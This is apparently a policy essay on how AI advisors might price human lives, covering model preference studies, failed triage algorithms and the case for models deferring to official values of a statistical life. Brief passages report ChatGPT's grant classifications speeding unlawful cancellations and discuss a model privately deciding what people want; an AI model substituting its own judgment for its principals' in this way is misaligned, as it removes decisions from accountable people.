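A forced choice may create the preference it appears to measure. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of nationalities with a neutral option, GPT-4o treated lives equally regardless of nationality. The original wording also raises doubt, because the question asked which state of the world the model would prefer, not whom it would save. News that doctors have saved someone from cholera in Chicago implies that Chicago has cholera. A model could reasonably prefer the same news from a country where cholera is common, without valuing Americans less.

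The researchers reply that forced choices can reveal indifference. A model with no preference tends to pick the option in the same position every time, so averaging over both orders of the options gives an even split. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between nationalities, the method should have shown a rate of one to one. The researchers also specified that the people had a terminal illness found in every country and would otherwise die, and the results barely changed.

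This is a good answer to the claim that the rankings are just artefacts. A neutral option also has a weakness, because a model can use it to avoid an awkward question, which an advisor cannot do when the client can fund only one of two programmes. But the researchers also found that exchange rates move much closer to one-to-one when models reason before choosing. The ten-to-one rate therefore describes the answers GPT-4o gives without reasoning first, whereas an official would more often read advice that the model had reasoned through.

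These experiments are also unsuitable for setting an official price, because the model compares a life with money it would receive itself, and a chatbot has no obvious use for $1 million. A transport ministry instead compares a life with taxes or with other things its budget could buy.

Evidence is mixed on whether fitted preferences predict what models do. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the models had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance, whereas work done after the models were urged to try hard won 77% of comparisons. *Jointly Modeling Preferences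 and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing economic games took more money for themselves than their earlier answers predicted.

With an AI advisor, however, the concern is what it recommends rather than how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations. A model's ranking of lives may therefore affect its recommendations even if it has no effect on the quality of its essays.

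Advice also depends on what the model knows about the client. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms for a user and found that the choices generally implied higher prices for extras than real guests would pay. Describing the user as a business traveller raised these prices, and describing the user as a student on a budget lowered them. A model's prices may be inconsistent even for one user. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no single set of dollar values fitted models' answers to different types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

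In the experiment closest to a regulator's problem, Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models whether a household should vote for cleaner rivers and lakes in exchange for an annual tax for five years. The policies and wording came from a survey of real households. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 first-round trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. But when the researchers asked for the most the household should pay, the model's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, even though the household in that version earned $100,000.

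The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were much more coherent. Their support fell as the tax rose, and their willingness to pay rose with income and the size of the improvement. But their prices were on average about four and six times those of the people surveyed. For a modest improvement in local waters, willingness to pay was $316 a year for people, $1,155 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Alexander and Kling point out that the tests show only that a model's answers are consistent with each other, not that they are right.

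There seems to be no equivalent test for policies that prevent deaths. If a model also overpriced preventing a death by a factor of four, it would recommend a rule costing $50 million per death prevented, which would be rejected under the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million.

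## How triage algorithms have failed

A triage algorithm is a rule or model that ranks people for scarce care or services. Even an algorithm that puts no monetary value on life favours some people's health over others'. Hospitals, insurers and governments adopted triage algorithms long before language models, so there is more evidence of how they fail in practice.

### Past spending as a stand-in for need

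Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

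The software used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not their race, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had worse access to care and less reason to trust it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

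To measure the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

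To reduce the bias, the researchers changed what the software predicted. They trained new versions on the same kind of data, still without race. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the software predicted total costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The second version was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, but the programme was supposed to help people manage their illnesses. The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to test an index that combined health and cost. The index removed 84% of the bias on one measure.

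New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the software, Impact Pro. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it.

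Leaving out race had not protected Black patients, but including it can also harm them. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a kidney function formula whose race adjustment implies that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, which could delay Black patients' access to a transplant. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the Optum case to study how the choice of risk factors affects who gets help. For example, adding a patient's distance from a clinic might improve predictions of spending because people who live far away get less care, but it would then push the patients with the worst access further down the list.

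### The five-year window in the UK liver score

Until 2018, the transplant centre closest to a British liver donor got the first offer and chose its sickest suitable patient. A national score now allocates most livers from donors who died after a brain injury, which are about half the supply. Local doctors still allocate the rest.

The score combines facts about the donor, such as age and blood group, with facts about each patient, such as recent test results. It predicts each patient's survival over the next five years with and without this particular liver. NHS Blood and Transplant explains that the benefit is the area between the two survival curves, which is the extra time the patient can expect to live within those five years. The patient with the largest benefit gets the first offer.

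The algorithm counts only the years of life a transplant adds within the first five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live four years without a liver transplant and 34 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and ten with it. The transplant would add 30 years to the younger patient's life and nine to the older patient's. But within the five-year window, it adds one year for the younger patient and four for the older, so the older patient ranks higher.

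That order makes sense if the 30-year-old can wait for another liver and the 65-year-old can't. It is harder to defend when the younger patient is also close to death. If both would die within a year without a transplant, they gain the same four years inside the window, and the decades the younger patient would gain after it don't count. If the model then predicts that young people survive even slightly longer without a transplant, it ranks the younger patient lower. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant no matter how ill they are.

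Agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. The gap alone doesn't prove the liver allocation score is unfair, since less ill patients can safely wait longer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison's 2023 letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, also raised concern about results that made no medical sense and argued for more transparency.

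A longer window would give younger patients more credit, but it would rely on less certain predictions. Another option is to go back to treating the sickest first. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says most national schemes work this way and that doctors can predict who will die without a transplant better than who will live long after one. But some of the sickest patients gain little time from a new liver. A third option is to choose whoever will live longest after the operation, which would leave more of the sickest patients to die waiting.

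The NHS has adjusted the score without replacing it. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, it updated the underlying estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital. A wider review of the scheme's goals was due to report in summer 2025, but the scheme was still running that autumn. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from 3 October, lists two changes from the previous version, neither to the five-year window.

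### Ventilator rules in the Covid-19 pandemic

Intensive care units normally treat the sickest patients first. Under crisis guidelines, when there are too few ventilators, they should favour the patients most likely to survive. Suppose a ventilator doubles anyone's chance of survival, and only one is available for two patients whose chances without it are 20% and 40%. Giving it to the weaker patient leaves both at 40%, for an expected 0.8 survivors. Giving it to the stronger patient leaves them at 20% and 80%, for an expected 1.0.

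Triage guidelines differed in what they aimed to maximize. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) contrasts New York's guidelines, which aimed to "save the most lives", with Italian recommendations that also considered life expectancy. If a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old were equally likely to survive, New York's goal would favour neither, while the Italian recommendations would favour the 25-year-old. Regulators make the same choice when they decide between a value of a statistical life and a value per life year.

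US states also differed in how they measured a patient's chances. A 2020 review led by the physician Gina Piscitello found guidelines in 26 states. Fifteen ranked adults by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives up to four points for failure in each of six organ systems. Six considered whether other illnesses limited the patient's life expectancy. A patient with advanced cancer but few failing organs could therefore rank near the top in one state and much lower in a neighbouring one.

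Some states singled out people with disabilities. A 2010 Alabama plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for ventilators. In 2020, federal civil-rights officials resolved complaints against Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah, which withdrew or revised their rules.

The SOFA score predicted deaths from Covid-19 poorly. A 2021 study in *JAMA*, led by Robert Raschke, compared the scores of 675 patients on ventilators with their outcomes. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the score identified the one who died 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 66% for age alone. Doctors had developed the score to describe organ failure in sepsis, but many Covid patients had mainly lung problems, so their scores were too similar to predict who would die.

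Even perfect predictions of death would have been a flawed basis for the ranking, because they don't measure how much a ventilator would help each patient. If a ventilator raises one patient's chance of survival from 70% to 90% and another's from 10% to 50%, the first is more likely to survive, but the second gains twice as much, so treating the second would save more lives on average. The harm from these rules was mostly potential, because New York never formally put its guidelines into effect.

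### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care or rehabilitation after a hospital stay by comparing details such as the patient's age, diagnosis and living situation with the records of past patients. Its main users are Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated the software and its maker, NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns. They reported on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day.

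A prediction of how long a patient will need care may be accurate on average and still be a bad rule for ending payment. If half of similar patients needed more than 17 days, a plan that stops paying on day 17 cuts off half of them too early. The patients harmed most are those who recover slowly for reasons missing from the data.

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors' judgments even though it knew the tool was often wrong. According to the complaint, patients who appealed got more than 90% of denials reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth answered that it uses the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

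The 90% figure can't establish how many of all the denials were wrong, because few patients appealed and those with strong cases are more likely to do so. If 0.2% of 1,000 denied patients appealed, only two denials would be reviewed. The low appeal rate is also a serious problem in itself. A frail patient may have to pay for care or leave before an appeal is over, and an insurer that rarely hears from the people it wrongly refused has little reason to correct the software.

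In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and bad faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Since 2024, Medicare's rules have explicitly required plans to base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, so a plan may consult a prediction but cannot end coverage based on it alone.

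### Language models as allocators

Researchers have begun testing language models on the same kinds of decision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients should receive a single kidney. They compared the models' answers with those people gave when presented with the same choices in earlier studies.

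In one experiment, people and AI models chose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models mostly agreed with the human majority when patients differed only in age or drinking, but several gave less weight to dependents than people did. The models' answers also varied far less. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for each model. When the researchers offered a coin toss as a third option, people chose it regularly, but most models almost never did.

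The differences were larger when choices involved trade-offs. In a second experiment, which added general health, people usually put age ahead of drinking but sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. These rules have no exchange rate, because no improvement in one patient's health could make up for a difference in age or drinking.

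Fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen-3-14B, on 3,960 human decisions raised its accuracy in predicting further decisions from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did slightly better. The fine-tuned models also learned to toss a coin, but they mostly did so when the person had made a choice instead.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite problem. It tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed only in whether they had harmed their own health, such as by smoking or drinking heavily. Models and people rated such patients' responsibility for their behaviour almost identically, at an average of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, while models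 did so in 9.4% of cases with reasoning and 24.7% without it. The models usually chose at random instead.

Hosseini and colleagues point to the cases to explain why the two studies differ. Their two patients had the same medical prospects, so a model that refused to punish past behaviour had no other reason to prefer either one. In the earlier study, a model could nearly always find some difference it considered relevant. The wording of the random option doesn't explain the gap, because the newer models also preferred to choose at random when the researchers called it a coin toss.

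The models rated rationing care by blame as more unfair than people did. This disagreement with most people isn't necessarily a failure, since many ethicists also think doctors should not ration care this way. The risk is that a doctor might miss the disagreement. A doctor who sees a model rate a patient as responsible for an illness might assume that its recommendation takes this into account.

The third study concerns rare diseases, whose treatments can cost more than $2 million a dose. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases in which two defensible actions served different values, such as a patient's wishes and the fair use of resources. The models had to answer with a single letter. They chose the action that served justice in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered one, a higher rate than for any other value. Most of these choices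 favoured an equal distribution of resources, and fewer gave priority to the patients in greatest need.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the models' values depended on who was deciding. With OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of following a patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. But the researchers compared different cases rather than changing only the decision-maker in the same case, and the cases about fairness almost always involved committees. The models may therefore have been responding to the type of dilemma rather than to who was deciding. GPT-4.1 also wrote the first drafts of the cases, so the kinds of dilemmas it tends to generate may have shaped the results.

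*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The study put 50 dilemmas to 12 models and 25 physicians, and told the models to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient. The models differed in their priorities, but most models fell within the physicians' range. This makes it less likely that language models always prefer equal division in medical settings.

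The same study confirms that models' answers conceal disagreement among physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians, yet a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. A doctor with firm views affects only that doctor's patients, and other patients can see someone else. If thousands of clinics use the same model, its answers become policy without a committee adopting them.

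### Where algorithms did better

An algorithm with a serious flaw can still improve on clinicians and older rules, which also make mistakes. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the liver score is meant to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Before the change, 10% to 11% of adult patients on the ordinary waiting list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Afterwards the figure ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. Patient survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

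These figures suggest a modest gain at best, and the pandemic makes them hard to interpret. Other research found that the score moved livers from younger to older patients, reduced deaths soon after patients joined the list and evened out death rates across ages. Older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting, so the shift that looks like discrimination by one measure corrected an imbalance in death rates.

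In the American care programme, software that predicted illness would have chosen sicker patients than the doctors did. The patients actually enrolled had 3.3% of all the chronic illnesses in the hospital's population. A group of the same size chosen by predicted illness would have had 7.6%, and one chosen by predicted cost would have had 4.7%. So even cost, the wrong target, would have been better than the existing process at finding sick people, although it would have found fewer of the sick Black patients. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who had to follow eligibility rules that the simulation ignored.

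Language models may help with the medical part of these decisions too. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a simulated liver transplant committee of AI agents that accurately identified the patients likely to benefit. The kidney experiments tested only a different task, deciding how much each person's benefit should count.

### Which failures involve conflicting prices

| Failure | Where it occurred | Did official prices conflict? |
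|---|---|---|
| A wrong stand-in for need | Spending in the US care programme; average length of stay in nH Predict, if the allegations are true | No |
| A hidden value choice | The liver score's five-year window; lives or life years in ventilator rules; equal division in rare-disease cases | Sometimes |
| A rule moved to a setting it did not fit | The SOFA score in Covid-19 | No |
| No practical way to appeal | nH Predict, if the allegations are true | No |

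An inaccurate proxy for need causes harm even when everyone agrees on the price of life. If every American institution had used the same value of a statistical life (VSL), the care programme would still have passed over sicker Black patients, because it mismeasured how ill they were. A shared VSL would not have corrected SOFA scores either, because they could not reliably predict which patients would die.

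A Medicare plan has to cover care that meets Medicare's criteria, so the nH Predict lawsuit is about whether the company applied those criteria honestly, and official prices on life would not settle it. In principle, though, those prices could conflict in a case like this. Suppose 13 more days of care cost $6,500 and lower an 85-year-old's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death prevented, the lower risk is worth $14,200, more than the care costs. If the patient has six QALYs left, then at ICER's upper limit of $150,000 per QALY it is worth only $900.

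The liver score comes closer to a real conflict. When NICE assesses a drug, it counts the years gained over a patient's whole life, usually discounted by 3.5% a year. By that method, the 30-year-old in the earlier example gains about 16 discounted years and the 65-year-old about seven, which reverses the score's order. So the NHS counts a patient's sixth year of survival when it buys a drug but not when it allocates a liver. The two rules do not directly conflict, because money saved on drugs cannot buy another donated liver, but the NHS would struggle to justify the difference.

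Rare diseases involve an actual choice between official prices. A treatment that costs £900,000 and adds ten QALYs costs £90,000 per QALY, which is far above NICE's standard threshold but below £100,000, the lowest limit NICE uses for ultra-rare diseases. A model that favours equal division would tend to reject the treatment, in effect applying the standard threshold even where NICE has decided that the higher one applies.

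## The case for using the local figure

The simplest way to stop a model from overriding a threshold that NICE has chosen is to make it use the local figure. This is deference, which means using another's judgment because of who made it, whether or not one would have made the same judgment. The case for deference rests on legal authority, democratic legitimacy, expertise and predictability, but some official prices have only one or two of these in their favor.

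### Legal authority

The law gives certain bodies the power to make certain decisions, and choosing a price on life is part of making them. Neither an AI system nor its developer has that power, so an AI advisor that substitutes its own price takes over part of a decision that belongs to one of those bodies.

In May 2026, a federal court held the government responsible for classifications it had obtained from ChatGPT. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave the chatbot descriptions of federal humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. The government argued that the chatbot's answers had only provided context. The court replied that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional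 purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. By the same logic, a VSL that a model makes up becomes the agency's VSL once an official adopts the analysis.

The same case also shows a risk of deference. ChatGPT did what the government wanted, which sped up cancellations that the court found unconstitutional, partly because they targeted disfavoured ideas. But a government's legal authority covers only lawful choices, so the argument for using its figure doesn't extend to unlawful figures. An AI advisor should refuse, for example, to apply the dollars-per-QALY cut-offs that Congress has banned in Medicare.

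### Democratic legitimacy

Reasonable people disagree about how much to spend on preventing a death, and better data will not end the disagreement. Institutions that the public can vote out, sue or lobby therefore have a better claim to choose the figure than a private company does. If official prices come from such institutions and a model's prices don't, the AI advisor should use the official ones. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in general. Democratic laws ideally come from open and accountable processes, whereas companies write most of the rules for AI systems with little public input. The paper proposes legal compliance as a minimum standard for these systems, not the only one.

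The weak premise is the one about where official prices come from. Congress never voted for a VSL of $14.2 million. Livermore, a law professor, argues that agencies have led the White House on the methods of cost-benefit analysis, and cites the VSL as an example of the EPA's influence. A price that looks like the public's choice may therefore be mostly the work of a few government economists. A private insurer's price has even less democratic legitimacy, since insurers are not elected.

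Agencies answer to legislatures for the figures they set. Congress stopped the EPA from discounting older people's lives, and a British minister had to explain NICE's new threshold to Parliament. If a software update changes a model's implied price, nobody votes on it and possibly nobody notices. Agencies' accountability is a good reason to prefer their figures to a model's. It doesn't justify using an insurer's figure, which needs a contract or a statute behind it.

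### Expertise

Estimating a VSL is technical work, and specialists have reviewed the studies behind the main official figures. Nobody has reviewed the price a model implies, so the official figure is more likely to be right. Legal scholars have long made a similar argument about judges. The talk *US Courts on Agency Valuation of Environmental Benefits* attributes to Cass Sunstein, Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule the view that courts should mostly defer to agencies on cost-benefit analysis because agency experts are better qualified to answer technical questions. The talk takes the opposite view for environmental benefits.

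This argument gets weaker as models improve. The newest of the 26 studies behind the EPA's guideline figure dates from 1991. A current model could combine the research published since then into a new estimate, which might well be better than the EPA's.

But the agency would still have to check the model's estimate. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* advises agencies not to use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. An official can confirm in a minute that an analysis uses $14.2 million, but confirming a new VSL means going back through the studies. If the new estimate holds up, the agency should adopt it for all its rules. Using it in only one analysis would repeat the mistake of the EPA's air office, which departed from the agency's own guidelines. There is also little evidence so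 far that models' own prices are better. Even the most coherent models in Alexander and Kling's experiment priced cleaner water far above what real households would pay.

### Predictability

People affected by a decision should be able to find out beforehand what price it will use, and similar cases should get the same price. A published figure makes both possible, unlike a model's own price, which can change with the model, the task and the wording of the question.

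Telling a model to use the local figure may not be enough, however. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can disagree about whether the same conduct complies with the same written rule. "Use the department's VSL" is ambiguous, since HHS alone publishes a low, a central and a high estimate. Using 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, the researchers made judgments more consistent by rewriting ambiguous rules and by specifying how to interpret them. An agency could likewise specify the estimate, dollar year, discount rate and range to test.

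Consistency has no value in itself if the price is wrong, because a VSL that is too low will be too low in every rule. But critics can find an error in a published figure and get it corrected everywhere at once, which they cannot do with errors scattered across thousands of chatbot answers. Local figures are consistent only within each agency, so two agencies can still price the same child's death differently.

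### Raz's test, applied to a number

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when deference is justified. He argued that someone normally has authority over you if obeying them helps you follow the reasons that already apply to you better than judging for yourself would. A pharmacist who makes fewer mistakes using a dosing table than working out each dose should follow the table. Raz also argued that the authority's instruction replaces your own weighing of those reasons. If the pharmacist weighed the table against a separate calculation, the patient's weight and age would count twice.

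Expertise and predictability fit Raz's account well. Experts know more than most of the people who defer to them, and analysts can coordinate by using a common figure instead of each choosing their own. Legal power and elections fit less well, because a body can have both and still choose badly. Raz also makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A patient choosing a treatment might claim that exception, but an AI advisor can't, because the decision isn't its own.

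Raz was mainly concerned with instructions, but an official price is partly an instruction and partly an estimate, and combining two estimates can be more accurate than using either alone. Suppose the official VSL has a typical error of $3 million and a model's own estimate has a typical error of $6 million. If the errors are independent, a weighted average with 80% of the weight on the official figure has a typical error of about $2.7 million, slightly less than that of the official figure alone.

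The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the model learned from the same wage studies and from documents containing the official figures. In this example, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more, giving the model's estimate any weight makes the average less accurate. Even when averaging would help, two offices that averaged differently would use different prices and lose the benefit of a common price.

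A civil servant can use $14.2 million in an analysis while believing that $10 million is closer to the truth, just as they can carry out a decision they disagree with. An AI advisor can do the same. It can say "the rule passes at the department's VSL", which is true whatever the right price is, without endorsing that price by saying "the rule is worth its cost". The advisor can therefore defer on which figure to use without deferring on what it asserts about that figure. It also owes this deference only for the purpose for which the body issued the figure, so it need not apply Transportation's VSL to a widow's insurance claim.

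Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones, which people can spot without redoing the work. If someone adds thirty numbers and exactly one has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, even if it is off by very little. Another total might be off by thousands, and no one would notice without redoing the addition. Raz leaves open whether a clear mistake cancels an authority's claim, but points out that such a limit would not require people to redo the authority's work. A VSL in 2006 dollars presented as today's value is a clear mistake. A VSL based on the wrong studies may be a great mistake, but an advisor would have to repeat the research to know.

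### A case where rules choose the price

Courts sometimes have to choose between two states' official prices, and they have rules for this. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. In the case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her non-economic harm, such as pain and lost enjoyment of life, at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so which state's law applies is worth $500,000 to Parker.

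The experiment varied where the court sat, where the crash happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived at the time. The crash always happened in either Kansas or Nebraska and both people lived in the other, so the two approaches gave opposite answers.

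Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same findings, arguments, statutes and precedents that the judges received, and ran it 25 times on each of the eight versions.

| Court | Judges who applied the required law | GPT-5 runs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (standard) | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Sympathy had no detectable effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. The law called for the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. They may have disliked the cap, though the sample is too small to be sure. Two of those who departed from Wyoming's rule cited a public-policy exception to avoid the cap. Many other departures look like mistakes. In 14 of the 26 departures under South Dakota's standard, the judge relied on where the parties lived at the time of the trial instead of the crash.

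Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. GPT-4o did so in 90% of runs, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never the rule, apparently because it chose the parties' home state whatever the law required. Posner and Saran examined 21 wrong rulings by GPT-4o and found that seven mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap.

A recent model can therefore reliably apply a rule that selects the local figure, even when the result is harsh for a badly injured person. But the test was easier than much office work because the file contained all the relevant law. The researchers also acknowledge that running one model 200 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling 200 judges.

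The experiment can't show what a model would or should do when no rule selects a figure. No rule like Wyoming's tells an advisor which VSL to use for a programme that two departments run together. South Dakota's standard comes closest to that situation, and Posner and Saran doubt that the law there had only one right answer. The standard lets a court weigh several connections to each state, so some of the judges may have used their discretion properly, and the true gap between them and GPT-5 may be smaller than the measured one. If so, a reader could not tell from GPT-5's 100 identical rulings that the law allowed more than one answer.

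Posner and Saran also have doubts about formalism itself, the strict application of legal rules regardless of the consequences. Legal realists hold that judges sometimes depart from the formal law to avoid injustice, and that this helps the law develop and keeps the public willing to accept it. If so, perfect compliance could endanger the rule of law. Posner and Saran end by asking whether models are becoming better judges than humans or worse. The worry is smaller for an AI advisor, which leaves the ruling to a person, but not if that person simply signs what the model drafts.

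### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to defer, within limits, to the organizations that deploy them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, from January 2026, compares an operator (a business or agency that builds a service on the model) to a relatively but not unconditionally trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral terms and not volunteer opinions, much like a civil servant. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document, adds that the company may issue specific guidelines, on medical advice for example, that take priority over general helpfulness.

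OpenAI's chain of command runs from the company to developers and then to users. OpenAI doesn't have models obey only instructions that seem good for society because, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The version of 29 October 2026 adds more about judgment, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to handle situations their instructions don't address while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may raise overlooked consequences, but it should not treat its prediction of what people would decide as a decision they have made. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions.

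Under either company's guidance, an agency can tell a model to use the agency's VSL, and the model should do so even if its own answers imply a different price. It could also mention that the figure looks out of date. The guidance is less helpful when the operator supplies no price, because a balanced account of several views doesn't provide the single number the calculation needs. The guidance also complicates the democratic argument, because models defer to public institutions partly on the instructions of private companies, which can change those instructions.

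### What US courts require of agencies

US courts review whether an agency reasoned properly, but they do not prescribe a VSL. Under the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision (1983), a rule is arbitrary if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. *FCC v. Fox* (2009) requires an agency that changes a policy to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The agency doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. An agency could therefore lower its VSL after a new review of the evidence, but lowering it without explanation would risk a court striking down the rule.

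Courts do not overturn a rule for every error in its benefit-cost analysis. In *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Cecot and Viscusi (2015) examined 38 court decisions. They quote one ruling that a serious flaw in the analysis can make a rule unreasonable, and another in which the judges were reluctant to overturn a complex rule over "a single apparently erroneous datum". An unexplained change to a VSL would presumably matter most when it decides whether a rule passes.

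Leaving out a value is riskier. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California rejected a fuel-economy rule because the Department of Transportation had not put a dollar value on lower carbon emissions. The department said the value was uncertain, and the court answered that it might be, but it was certainly not zero. Caroline Cecot argues in *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, published in The Regulatory Review, that refusing to price a rule's largest health benefits looks very much like ignoring an important aspect of the problem.

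Courts have also objected to implied prices. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on most asbestos products, partly because banning three of them would have cost $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives, or $30 million to $40 million per life. Most scholars who have written about the decision condemn it, but *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (Masur and Posner, 2017) defends it on the ground that the EPA's analysis was defective.

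For an AI advisor, this makes the agency's published figure the safe choice, and an official must explain any departure from it. A post on Notice & Comment observes that the law requires policymakers to give cogent written reasons, and that language models can quickly produce prose that looks like them. That ease is part of the danger, because a justification that a model writes after the number is chosen is not evidence of why the agency chose it.

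### Four hard cases

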